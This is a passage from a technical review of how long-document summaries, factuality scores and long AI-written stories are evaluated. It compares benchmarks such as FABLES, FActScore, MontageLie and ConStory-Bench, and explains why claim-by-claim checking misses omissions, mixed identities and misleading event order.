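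Chang and colleagues found 840 errors in updated summaries and 353 in merged ones, even though the model always has an account of the story so far when it updates. They used 100 recently published books, because GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised summaries of them. Four annotators read the summaries but not the books, marked each passage that confused them and wrote down the question it raised. When they later checked one another's marks, they agreed with about 80% of them.

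| Error type | What confuses the reader | Errors per 100 sentences, updating | Errors per 100 sentences, merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The time or viewpoint changes abruptly | 2.23 | 1.56 |
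| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts of the story conflict | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is faulty | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In total, updating produced about 22 errors per 100 sentences and merging about 13. Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the updating instructions, which at every chunk require the model to choose what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary. Books in their collection averaged 190,000 tokens, or about 47 rounds of revision at 4,096 tokens per chunk. If one round deletes the sentence that introduces a character but keeps a later mention of him, the reader won't know who the "mysterious man" is.

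A second experiment supports this explanation. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the eight error types and scored each summary by its percentage of error-free sentences. When they increased Claude 2's chunk size from 2,048 tokens to 88,000, it needed about three rounds per book instead of about 93. Its score with updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9, while its score with merging hardly changed, from 91.1 to 90.3.

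Merging reduced every type of error except inconsistency. The model summarises distant chunks of the book separately, so one summary may describe a woman as a man's mother and another as his wife. The model that merges the summaries doesn't have the book, so it can't check which is right.

However, the difference between 0.97 and 1.03 is too small to show that merging causes contradictions. Based on the totals, annotators found roughly 37 inconsistencies in the updated summaries and 29 in the merged ones. The merged summaries had fewer sentences, and at the updating rate they would have had 27 inconsistencies. Merging reduced the other seven error types by between 13% and 56%, which is a more telling comparison.

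The annotators also compared the summaries in pairs. They preferred the updated summary for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. They more often preferred the merged summary for structure (59% to 35%) and logical consistency (53% to 38%). Overall, they preferred the merged summary by only 54% to 44%, because some annotators would accept a little confusion in exchange for more detail.

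Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 compared the summaries with the books, so a clear summary of the wrong events could get a perfect score. For example, Claude 2's summary of Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning* named the wrong mother for a character, and a reader who didn't know the book would have no reason to doubt it. GPT-4's summary named the character's parents correctly in one place and incorrectly in another, so a careful reader could notice the conflict.

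### Summaries checked by people who had read the books

Comparing a summary with a book normally requires someone to read the book first, which is slow and expensive. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of that time and expense by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarised 26 of these books by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged whether each claim was faithful to the book. They could search the full text, and each book took about 11 hours. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

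| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims rated faithful | Claims rated unfaithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 65.4% |

The remaining claims were partly supported or impossible to verify. Only five summaries had every claim rated faithful.

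The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could usually read a whole book in one chunk. That may have helped, but chunk size can't be the only factor. GPT-4 Turbo's chunks were almost 50 times as long as GPT-4's, but its claims were no more faithful.

Many of the false claims were hard to disprove with a single passage. A direct statement in the book contradicted 36.8% of the 205 that Kim and colleagues examined. Refuting another 50.2% required indirect reasoning, often from several pieces of evidence. For example, one summary described a novel as non-linear and full of flashbacks. The reader rejected this because the story is largely linear, which one page can't show. Another reader wrote that, for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

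Kim and colleagues then tested whether models could do the checking. They used 723 claims from seven of the books, including 69 that the readers had rated unfaithful, and measured how well each method picked out those 69.

| What the checking model received | Checking model | F1 score on unfaithful claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 |
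| The quotations chosen by the human readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 |

A method that labelled every claim unfaithful would score 0.174, so the excerpts added little. Even quotations picked by people who knew the book were of limited use, probably because they were short and made sense only in context. The same model did better when given the whole book, though no method was reliable enough to replace the human readers.

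### Why checking claims can't reveal an omission

The readers criticised about half of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for leaving out something important, even though they rated 91% of its claims faithful. Depending on the model, 33% to 65% of summaries lacked a key event. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. These figures come from free-form comments, and the readers didn't list every gap, so the true rates may be higher.

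An omission of this kind doesn't change whether any claim in the summary is true. Suppose a summary of a murder mystery contains 20 true claims but leaves out the murderer's confession in the last chapter. Suppose also that a second novel is identical except that nobody confesses. The same 20 claims could be a complete summary of the second novel. A reviewer who checks each claim against the right book will correctly mark all 20 true both times, so this method cannot detect the missing confession.

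The omissions that Chang and colleagues counted are different because they leave a visible gap. The reader meets the mysterious man in the summary and wonders who he is. If the model leaves him out entirely, the reader doesn't notice that anything is missing, and the coherence score improves.

To find a complete omission, a reviewer has to decide from the book what a good summary should contain, then check whether the summary contains it. Reviewers can divide some of this work by each listing the main events of one chapter. But the reviewer of chapter 3 has no reason to list a gardener's lost key if its importance emerges only in chapter 30, and no reviewer of a single chapter would list the sister's resentment. Omission is a global error even when the missing event takes up only one page, because the event's importance depends on the rest of the story.

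### Giving the merging model the original text

In plain merging, a mistake or gap in an early summary carries through to the end because the model never returns to the book. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to fix this by supplying passages from the original at each merging step. In some versions the model received the passages together with the earlier summaries, and in others it received the passages alone. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B on 194 recent books:

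| Method | Support in the book (AlignScore) | Agreement with an expert's summary (PRISMA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging with summaries and extracted sentences | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Merging with cited passages alone | 78.4 | 21.8 |

AlignScore measures whether the book supports what is in the summary. PRISMA compares the facts in the summary with those in an expert's summary in both directions, so a missing fact lowers the score. Merging with cited passages alone scored best on AlignScore and worst on PRISMA, so choosing a method only by support in the book would have meant choosing the one that covered the story least well. Ou and Lapata read summaries from the passages-only methods and found that many dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions at the expense of key events.

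Adding extracted passages to the summaries worked better than plain merging. Ou and Lapata checked the claims by hand for one novel and found that 72.7% were correct with the passages added, compared with 59.1% for plain merging. One novel isn't enough to establish the size of the improvement, but the expert-based scores also show an improvement.

Plain merging also beat the single pass on PRISMA, both for the books and for a collection of US court documents (48.2 to 41.5). This was not a fair test of reading the whole text at once, because Llama 3.1 can take in only 128,000 tokens. The books averaged 133,000 and the court documents 156,000, so Ou and Lapata had to cut the longer ones to fit. For the novel they checked by hand, the two methods were almost equal, with 60.0% of the single pass's claims correct.

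### Reading the whole book at once

Newer models can read almost any novel in full. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels of up to 488,000 tokens. They matched each sentence in these summaries, and in summaries from Wikipedia, to the chapters it described. Because the method starts from a list of chapters, it can show which chapters a summary leaves out.

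The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average. GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and the weakest small models about 45%. The models' figures combine runs with the full text and runs with only the title, where the models relied on memory. Across all nine models, having the text reduced the share of skipped chapters from 42% to 27%, so the best models probably skip fewer chapters than their combined figures suggest when they have the text. Wikipedia's editors skip chapters too, so skipping one isn't always a mistake. GPT 5.4 also wrote longer summaries than the editors did, which makes it easier to mention every chapter.

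Single-pass summaries have their own weakness, a bias towards endings. The human summaries leaned slightly towards the second half of the novels, and those by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned further. The bias was stronger when the models had the full text than when they had only the title, so reading a long input seems to contribute to it. Kim and colleagues had noticed the same bias in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries. Merging might reduce it, since the model has to summarise every part of the book first, but Hicke and colleagues did not test this.

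A model can write a less complete summary of a book from the full text than from memory. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 25 classics both ways. Each model wrote five summaries of every book from the text and five from memory, at each of two randomness settings. The same two models then judged which summary was more complete in pairs containing one of each kind. The full-text summaries usually won, but the summaries from memory won most comparisons for *Ulysses* and some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book in the set. Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were sometimes incomplete, although it had not reached its output limit. A model can't summarise a new novel or a company's internal report from memory, and a reader of the summary would also find it harder to notice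 that something was missing.

Models have also become better at checking summaries, and for some the choice between whole and divided review now makes little difference. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell accurate summaries of long fiction from inaccurate ones. In the divided version, a program matched each short segment of the summary to the most similar part of the source text, and the summary passed only if every segment passed. These are the balanced accuracies, where 0.5 is chance:

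| Model | Source length | Whole text and summary | In segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 64,000 tokens | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100,000 tokens | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64,000 tokens | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 100,000 tokens | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Each score comes from 100 summaries, so the small differences for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. DeepSeek-v3's score falls much more, probably because the "all must pass" rule turns a small error rate on segments into a large one on summaries. If a sound summary has 50 segments and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, the summary passes only 36% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, it passes 90% of the time. A more accurate model can therefore work in segments without much loss.

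That result applies to errors present in the summary, such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an invented event. None of *LongNovel*'s eight error categories covers omission.

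## Factuality scores that check one claim at a time

GPT-4 split the summaries of the novels into claims, and people who had read the books checked those claims. Automatic factuality scores use software for both steps. Most build on the score that *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model broke each biography into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported, or irrelevant to the person. The score of a biography y is the share of its facts that the source supports:

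f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every atomic fact a in A.

Here A is the list of atomic facts in y, |A| is its length, and C is the source. The bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A biography with 30 facts, 21 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 0.7. A system's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals.

ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. Human ratings cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether they support it. Its estimates differed from the human scores by less than 2%.

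Scoring facts separately avoids several problems with judging larger pieces of text. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even a single sentence often needs more than one verdict. An "all must pass" rule would give zero to a biography with two-thirds of its facts right, the same score as one with a tenth right. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that when a model judges a whole response at once, correct material can hide an isolated error.

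The formula gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a false claim that the person was convicted of murder. It also doesn't measure how much the biography covers, so a biography with only two facts, both true, scores 100%.

### Checking against the web

SAFE (2024), short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It first rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It then drops facts irrelevant to the question, searches for the rest, and judges each from the results. The rewriting step restores one link between parts of the text, since only the rest of the response shows which film a sentence refers to.

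*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both scores with human judgments of 786 facts. SAFE matched the human judgments on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. FActScore did worse mainly because it used a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page it used, about an actor in the film, doesn't mention this. SAFE took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore.

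SAFE also came with a measure that rewards coverage. If a response contains T facts and the search results support S of them, then

P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K) and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

where K is the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. The choice of K matters a great deal. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K set to 64 and 66.4 with K set to 178. K is also only a count. A biography of a murderer that leaves out the murder but gives 64 true facts about schools and houses has full recall at K = 64, so this measure doesn't solve the problem of omissions.

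Counting facts can also reward padding. FactGRPO, a method for training models to be more factual, uses a reward whose main term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If 80% of claims are supported, ten claims score 8/11, or 0.73, and fifty score 40/51, or 0.78, even if the extra claims don't answer the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FactGRPO and four other methods for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. That was at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers, so the reward didn't clearly lead to more padding.

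Irrelevance is a local error, because a checker given the question can spot an irrelevant claim without reading the rest of the output. Amatya and colleagues added a relevance check to VeriScore, a newer search-based score, and the share of claims credited fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. These figures are upper limits, because people who reviewed a sample of the removed claims agreed with only 55% of the removals.

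### Two men named Dick Hanley

FActScore depends only on how many facts a text contains and how many of them the source supports. An edit that changes neither number can't change the score, even if it changes the meaning, so FActScore can't detect errors introduced this way. F1@K can't detect them either.

For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee had Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley. The model combined two men of that name, giving the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of an American football coach (1970). Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography for one man or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

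A correct version would describe the swimmer in one paragraph and the coach in another. But the statement "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is worded the same in either man's biography, so a checker that is given only that statement has to return the same verdict for both. Confusing the two men is a global error because the sentence about the death is wrong only if the surrounding text is about the swimmer.

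Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, adds two steps before checking the facts. A reader or a model first groups the facts by the person they seem to describe, using only the biography, and then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group. D-FActScore then checks each fact against its group's page alone. Suppose a biography presents seven facts about the swimmer and three about the coach as one life. It would score 100% on FActScore and 70% on D-FActScore. If the biography kept the two men apart, each would have his own group and page, and both scores would be 100%.

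To see how often models mix people up, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for the name and asked for a biography. Annotators rated 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
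| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The two scores rank Llama and Tulu in opposite orders. Llama copied sentences closely from the passages, which kept the individual facts accurate, but it almost always wrote as if the passages were about one person. ChatGPT usually wrote that several people shared the name.

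These models are from 2023, and newer ones may confuse people less often. But FActScore's weakness would remain, because it would give the same paragraph a perfect score no matter who or what wrote it.

D-FActScore works best when each person has a separate page. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which profiles and publication lists belong to the same person. The automatic version also misses some cases where a model mixes up people with the same name. For Llama, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 8.9 points with automatic scoring and 16.4 with human annotators.

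Relations other than identity can also be wrong. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't cause the first, and neither FActScore nor D-FActScore checks the causal claim.

### True events in a misleading order

A text can also imply a false cause through the order in which it presents events. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. Their benchmark, MontageLie, tests whether automatic evaluators detect this kind of reordering.

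Zheng and colleagues started with human-written summaries of television episodes and literary works. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as the next thing that happened. The new summary has the same events as the original but a different story.

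To control the difficulty, they counted inversions, which are pairs of events that appear in the wrong order. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the degree of shuffling is

D = inversions / [n(n − 1)/2].

With five events there are ten pairs. Swapping the first two events reverses one pair, which gives D = 0.1.

| Difficulty | Degree of shuffling | Example with five events |
| --- | --- | --- |
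| Easy | 0.80 to 0.90 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| Medium | 0.55 to 0.65 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| Hard | 0.30 to 0.40 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 |
| Extreme | 0.05 to 0.15 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Lightly shuffled summaries are harder to catch because nearly everything is in the right place. But the measure doesn't show how misleading a summary is, since swapping two unrelated errands and swapping a crime with its motive both count as one inversion. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the lies and found that at least 96% at each level changed the meaning.

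The benchmark has 1,303 instances. Each contains a source text, a correct summary, four lies (one per level) and a paraphrase of each of these five summaries. The paraphrases may use flashbacks and similar devices, so an accurate summary can mention a later event first. An evaluator therefore has to work out when the events happened and can't rely on the order in which the summary mentions them.

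Zheng and colleagues report the results as AUC-ROC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. A perfect evaluator gets 100. Guessing gets 50, and so does giving every summary the same score, because every comparison is then a tie.

| Evaluator | What it judges at once | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
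| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | One atomic fact | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | One sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |

FActScore performed at chance on every level, as the blindness test predicts. The same model did better when it read the whole summary alongside the source. It did best on the most heavily shuffled lies, so it was probably responding to the order of events.

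AlignScore, a model trained to check sentences against a source, scored above chance but did no better on easy lies than on extreme ones. If it had detected the order, it should have done better on the easy lies. It may have detected differences in wording instead, since people wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the lies. ROUGE, which only counts words shared with the source, scored about 54 at every level, which fits this explanation.

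Even when it read the whole summary, GPT-4o-mini scored only 64.2, which is much closer to guessing than to a perfect score. The weakness of the models is a more likely reason than the length of the texts. Among the Qwen3 models, which also read the whole summary, the average score rose from 50.9 with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 with 32 billion. Length can't be the main reason, because the summaries average only 259 words and the sources about 4,200.

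These models are old, and current ones would probably do better when reading a whole text. GPT-5.2 did far better than chance on whole summaries in *LongNovel*, although reversed causes were only one of several kinds of error tested. A stronger model would not help FActScore in the same way, because each fact would still be true on its own. It could help only if the model that splits the text into facts included the order of events in them, as in "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John".

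The lies are also synthetic, and people who want to mislead rarely shuffle events at random. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real passages from company filings and judges them against the findings of later enforcement cases. One kind of passage attributes a rise in revenue to customer demand and leaves out that the company had booked sales too early. Each statement may be accurate, but the passage still misleads investors.

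*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models that read text and images could detect news previews that mislead by omission. The models often missed them. Those with extended reasoning caught more misleading previews but also flagged more sound ones, much as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the contradiction experiment. Both benchmarks concern omission and framing, so they don't show how well current models detect a false order.

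### Putting some of the relations back

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the facts. It separates events, such as a resignation, from descriptions, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It checks both kinds against the source, then puts the correct events into two orders, one following the source and one following the summary. The score is

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D,

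where α is the share of facts that are events, S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and S_O is 1 minus the degree of shuffling.

Suppose a summary has six events and four descriptions, all correct, but puts Amy's outing just before the violence when it came just after. One of the 15 pairs of events is out of order, so S_O is 14/15 and the summary scores 0.6 × 14/15 + 0.4 = 0.96. If the order were right but one description gave the wrong eye colour, the summary would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.90, so DoveScore deducts more for a wrong eye colour than for an ordering error that shifts the blame for the violence.

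This may be why DoveScore does badly on the subtlest lies. It averaged 65.3 on MontageLie, one point above the same model reading the whole text, but on the extreme level it scored 57.9, below the 58.6 for whole reading. The benchmark also suits DoveScore, because both use the same inversion count. Its advantage over whole reading is that it shows which facts are wrong and which events are out of order. It doesn't check for mixed identity and would accept the sentence about Mount Fuji.

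*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) addresses conflicts in the evidence. It assigns every claim and every retrieved passage a probability of being true, and links them by how strongly one supports or contradicts another. A claim starts at 50% and a passage from a trusted source at 99%. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. Together they lower the claim's probability to 32%. A third passage, which contradicts the second, raises it to 59%.

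In a test on 157 biographies with human-checked facts, using Llama 3.1 70B, FactReasoner's estimate of the share of true facts was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.16 for FActScore. The improvement came from comparing each claim with all the passages, including those retrieved for other claims. Adding links between passages made no difference, because most of the linked passages agreed. A biography with 31 claims and three passages for each could need almost 2,900 comparisons between claims and passages, plus more to link the passages.

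FactReasoner links claims to passages and passages to each other, but it doesn't link claims to other claims. A passage about the swimmer supports 1936, a passage about the coach supports 1970, and the system cannot represent that the biography presents them as one man. It would also accept Amy's story with the events in any order, since the source supports each event.

Other methods try to keep more context inside each claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a claim as a core statement with optional qualifiers. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" has a core statement about the population and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. Without the exclusion, a checker might compare the number with a total that includes the overseas departments and reject a true claim. TriQua counts the core and each qualifier separately,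 so if only the year is wrong, the sentence still gets two-thirds of the credit.

With the open model Qwen3.5-397B, TriQua's scores on the same 157 biographies differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, and VeriScore's by 0.090. The gain is small, but TriQua came closest to the human scores with all five models that Liu and colleagues tried.

Qualifiers can also record causes and sequences, so TriQua could store the "because" in the sentence about Mount Fuji as a qualifier and check it. Amy's story is harder to check, because the misleading order comes only from the position of the sentences. TriQua also splits long texts into chunks, of about 300 characters in one of the tests, and gives the model only the preceding chunk as context. It would therefore usually miss a relation between distant paragraphs.

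*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the splitting. Its system keeps each sentence whole and maps the links between the people, places and things in it. It checks simple sentences as a whole and examines the links separately only in complicated ones. Each map covers only one sentence, so the order of sentences doesn't affect the verdict.

Splitting a text into claims can also introduce errors. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes cases in which the model that extracts the claims replaces what the text says with information from its training. If a biography gave the wrong birth year and the model wrote down the right one, the checker would approve a year that the biography never gave. These replacements happened largely when the instructions invited the model to check facts against information from its training. The study did not measure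 the effect on factuality scores.

With recent models, splitting claims doesn't always help, even with local errors. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. Qwen3.5-122B got an F1 score of 87.6 when it judged each claim whole and 83.5 when it used TriQua. The score fell mostly because TriQua rejected a true claim if any one of its pieces failed. For the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the scores were almost equal, at 86.2 and 85.9. Smaller claims may make better search queries when a checker has to find its own evidence, but this test did not measure that.

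## Contradictions in long generated stories

Factuality scores compare a text with an outside source, but an invented story has none. Whether a character has blue eyes depends only on the rest of the story, so a checker can't verify the eye colour from one sentence.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening, a plot outline, or a beginning and an ending. An LLM judge, o4-mini, then checks the stories for errors in five categories, divided into 19 subtypes.

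| Category | Subtypes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline and plot | 6 | A box of donated books bears the date 1983, but a character remembers the donation from her schooldays in the late 1970s. |
| Characterisation | 4 | A man claims never to have seen a woman he spent time with earlier. |
| World-building | 3 | One major spell exhausts a magician, and later someone casts three with ease. |
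| Factual detail | 3 | A man's blue eyes turn emerald green. |
| Narrative style | 3 | The narration switches from "I" to "he" in the middle of a scene. |

The judge picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and has to quote both sides of every contradiction it reports, so people can check its verdicts. Not all of them hold up. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says it has been "about six years". The judge took the first statement to mean ten years on the road. But someone who set out in 1990 would have been travelling for six years in 1996, so the two statements may well agree.

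GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long. To allow for length, Li and colleagues use the *consistency error density* (CED), the number of errors e per 10,000 words in a story of w words:

CED = e / (w / 10,000).

A model's score is the average over its stories. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | CED |
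| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

For most models, errors of factual detail and of timeline and plot were the most common. The true rates are probably higher, since the judge found only 55% of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Of the errors it reported, 88% were correct. Two professional web novelists found between 14% and 17% of the planted errors, but they probably read fast, since they were paid $1 a story and finished all 200 in two days.

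### Where the errors fall

The two passages that contradict each other are often far apart. For contradictions about geography, the average distance was 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. For switches of narrative perspective, it was under 5%. A reviewer who read a thousand words at a time would catch many switches of perspective but would often see only one of the two passages in a geographical contradiction.

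Li and colleagues conclude that errors tend to appear around the middle of a story. That is earlier than one might expect, because a writer near the end has more established facts to contradict. In the geographical cases, the original fact appeared on average 20% of the way through the story, and the passage that contradicted it appeared at 39%. If the judge had picked pairs of passages at random, the average position would have been 50%. The models may make fewer errors late in a story, but the figures include only errors that the judge reported, and the judge may have searched the second half less thoroughly.

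Li and colleagues measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of two Qwen3 models' next-word predictions as the models generated stories. Entropy was 12% higher in faulty passages than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. A writing system could use this faint signal to decide which passages to compare with the rest of the story. High entropy alone doesn't show that a passage is faulty, since entropy is also high when there are many good ways to continue.

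### Plot holes in short stories

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) built a test that creates each error by joining two versions of a story. They started with fairy tales, myths and other short stories by human writers. Language models divided each story into three acts, picked a fact from the first act, and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. A program then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

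Suppose a miller is blind in the original story but can see in the rewritten version. When parts of the two are joined, a blind miller reads a letter in the third act. Each version may make sense on its own, and the error comes only from combining them.

At least three people checked each altered story, and 207 of about 300 passed. FlawedFictions combines these with 207 unaltered stories, and its stories average 731 words. The 200 fairy tales in a second set average 2,703 words. In the simpler task, a model decides whether a story has a plot hole. In the harder one, it must also point to at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. A model that always answers "no error" scores about 0.50 on both.

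| Reader | Short stories, detecting | Short stories, locating | Longer stories, detecting | Longer stories, locating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium reasoning | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

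Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories but did barely better than chance on stories about four times as long. The longer stories are all fairy tales from a different collection, so length may not explain the whole drop.

More reasoning seldom helped models locate the error. At its high setting, o3-mini used over 5,000 tokens of reasoning per story, compared with under 1,000 at its low setting, but it was worse at locating the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, as extended thinking raised its locating score on short stories from 0.55 to 0.66. Sclar and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on one supposed plot hole and kept arguing for it. Arguing through every pair of sentences in this way would also be impractical in a long story.

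All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer judge has since found planted contradictions in stories of 100,000 words.

Sclar and colleagues also tried a method in which a small model compared every pair of sentences and reported the pair most likely to conflict. It scored 0.53 for detecting plot holes and 0.04 for locating them. Its main problem was false alarms. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him during a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. The sentences about the sleep and the chase seem to conflict if the waking is left out. Comparing isolated sentences can therefore flag false contradictions as well as miss real ones.

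Leaving out a sentence can turn such an apparent contradiction into a real one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarised this tale, it left out the brothers, so its summary described a sleeping dragon chasing the prince.

The researchers then ran their best detector on modern retellings of the fairy tales by language models. It flagged plot holes in 14% of the originals and in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model. The detector makes mistakes, so these aren't the true rates of plot holes, but its mistakes would have to be much more common on retellings to explain the whole difference. The models often kept magical events from the original when they moved a story to a modern setting. A horse might speak to its owner, for example, without surprising anyone.

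### Why whole reading undercounts errors in a novel

A judge that reads a novel-length story all at once reports too few errors. Wan and Chen (2026) found this in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. They had an early version of their writing system write stories of three lengths from 20 prompts, then gave each complete story to a judge.

| Target length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Error subtypes reported per story | Subtypes per 10,000 words |
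| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

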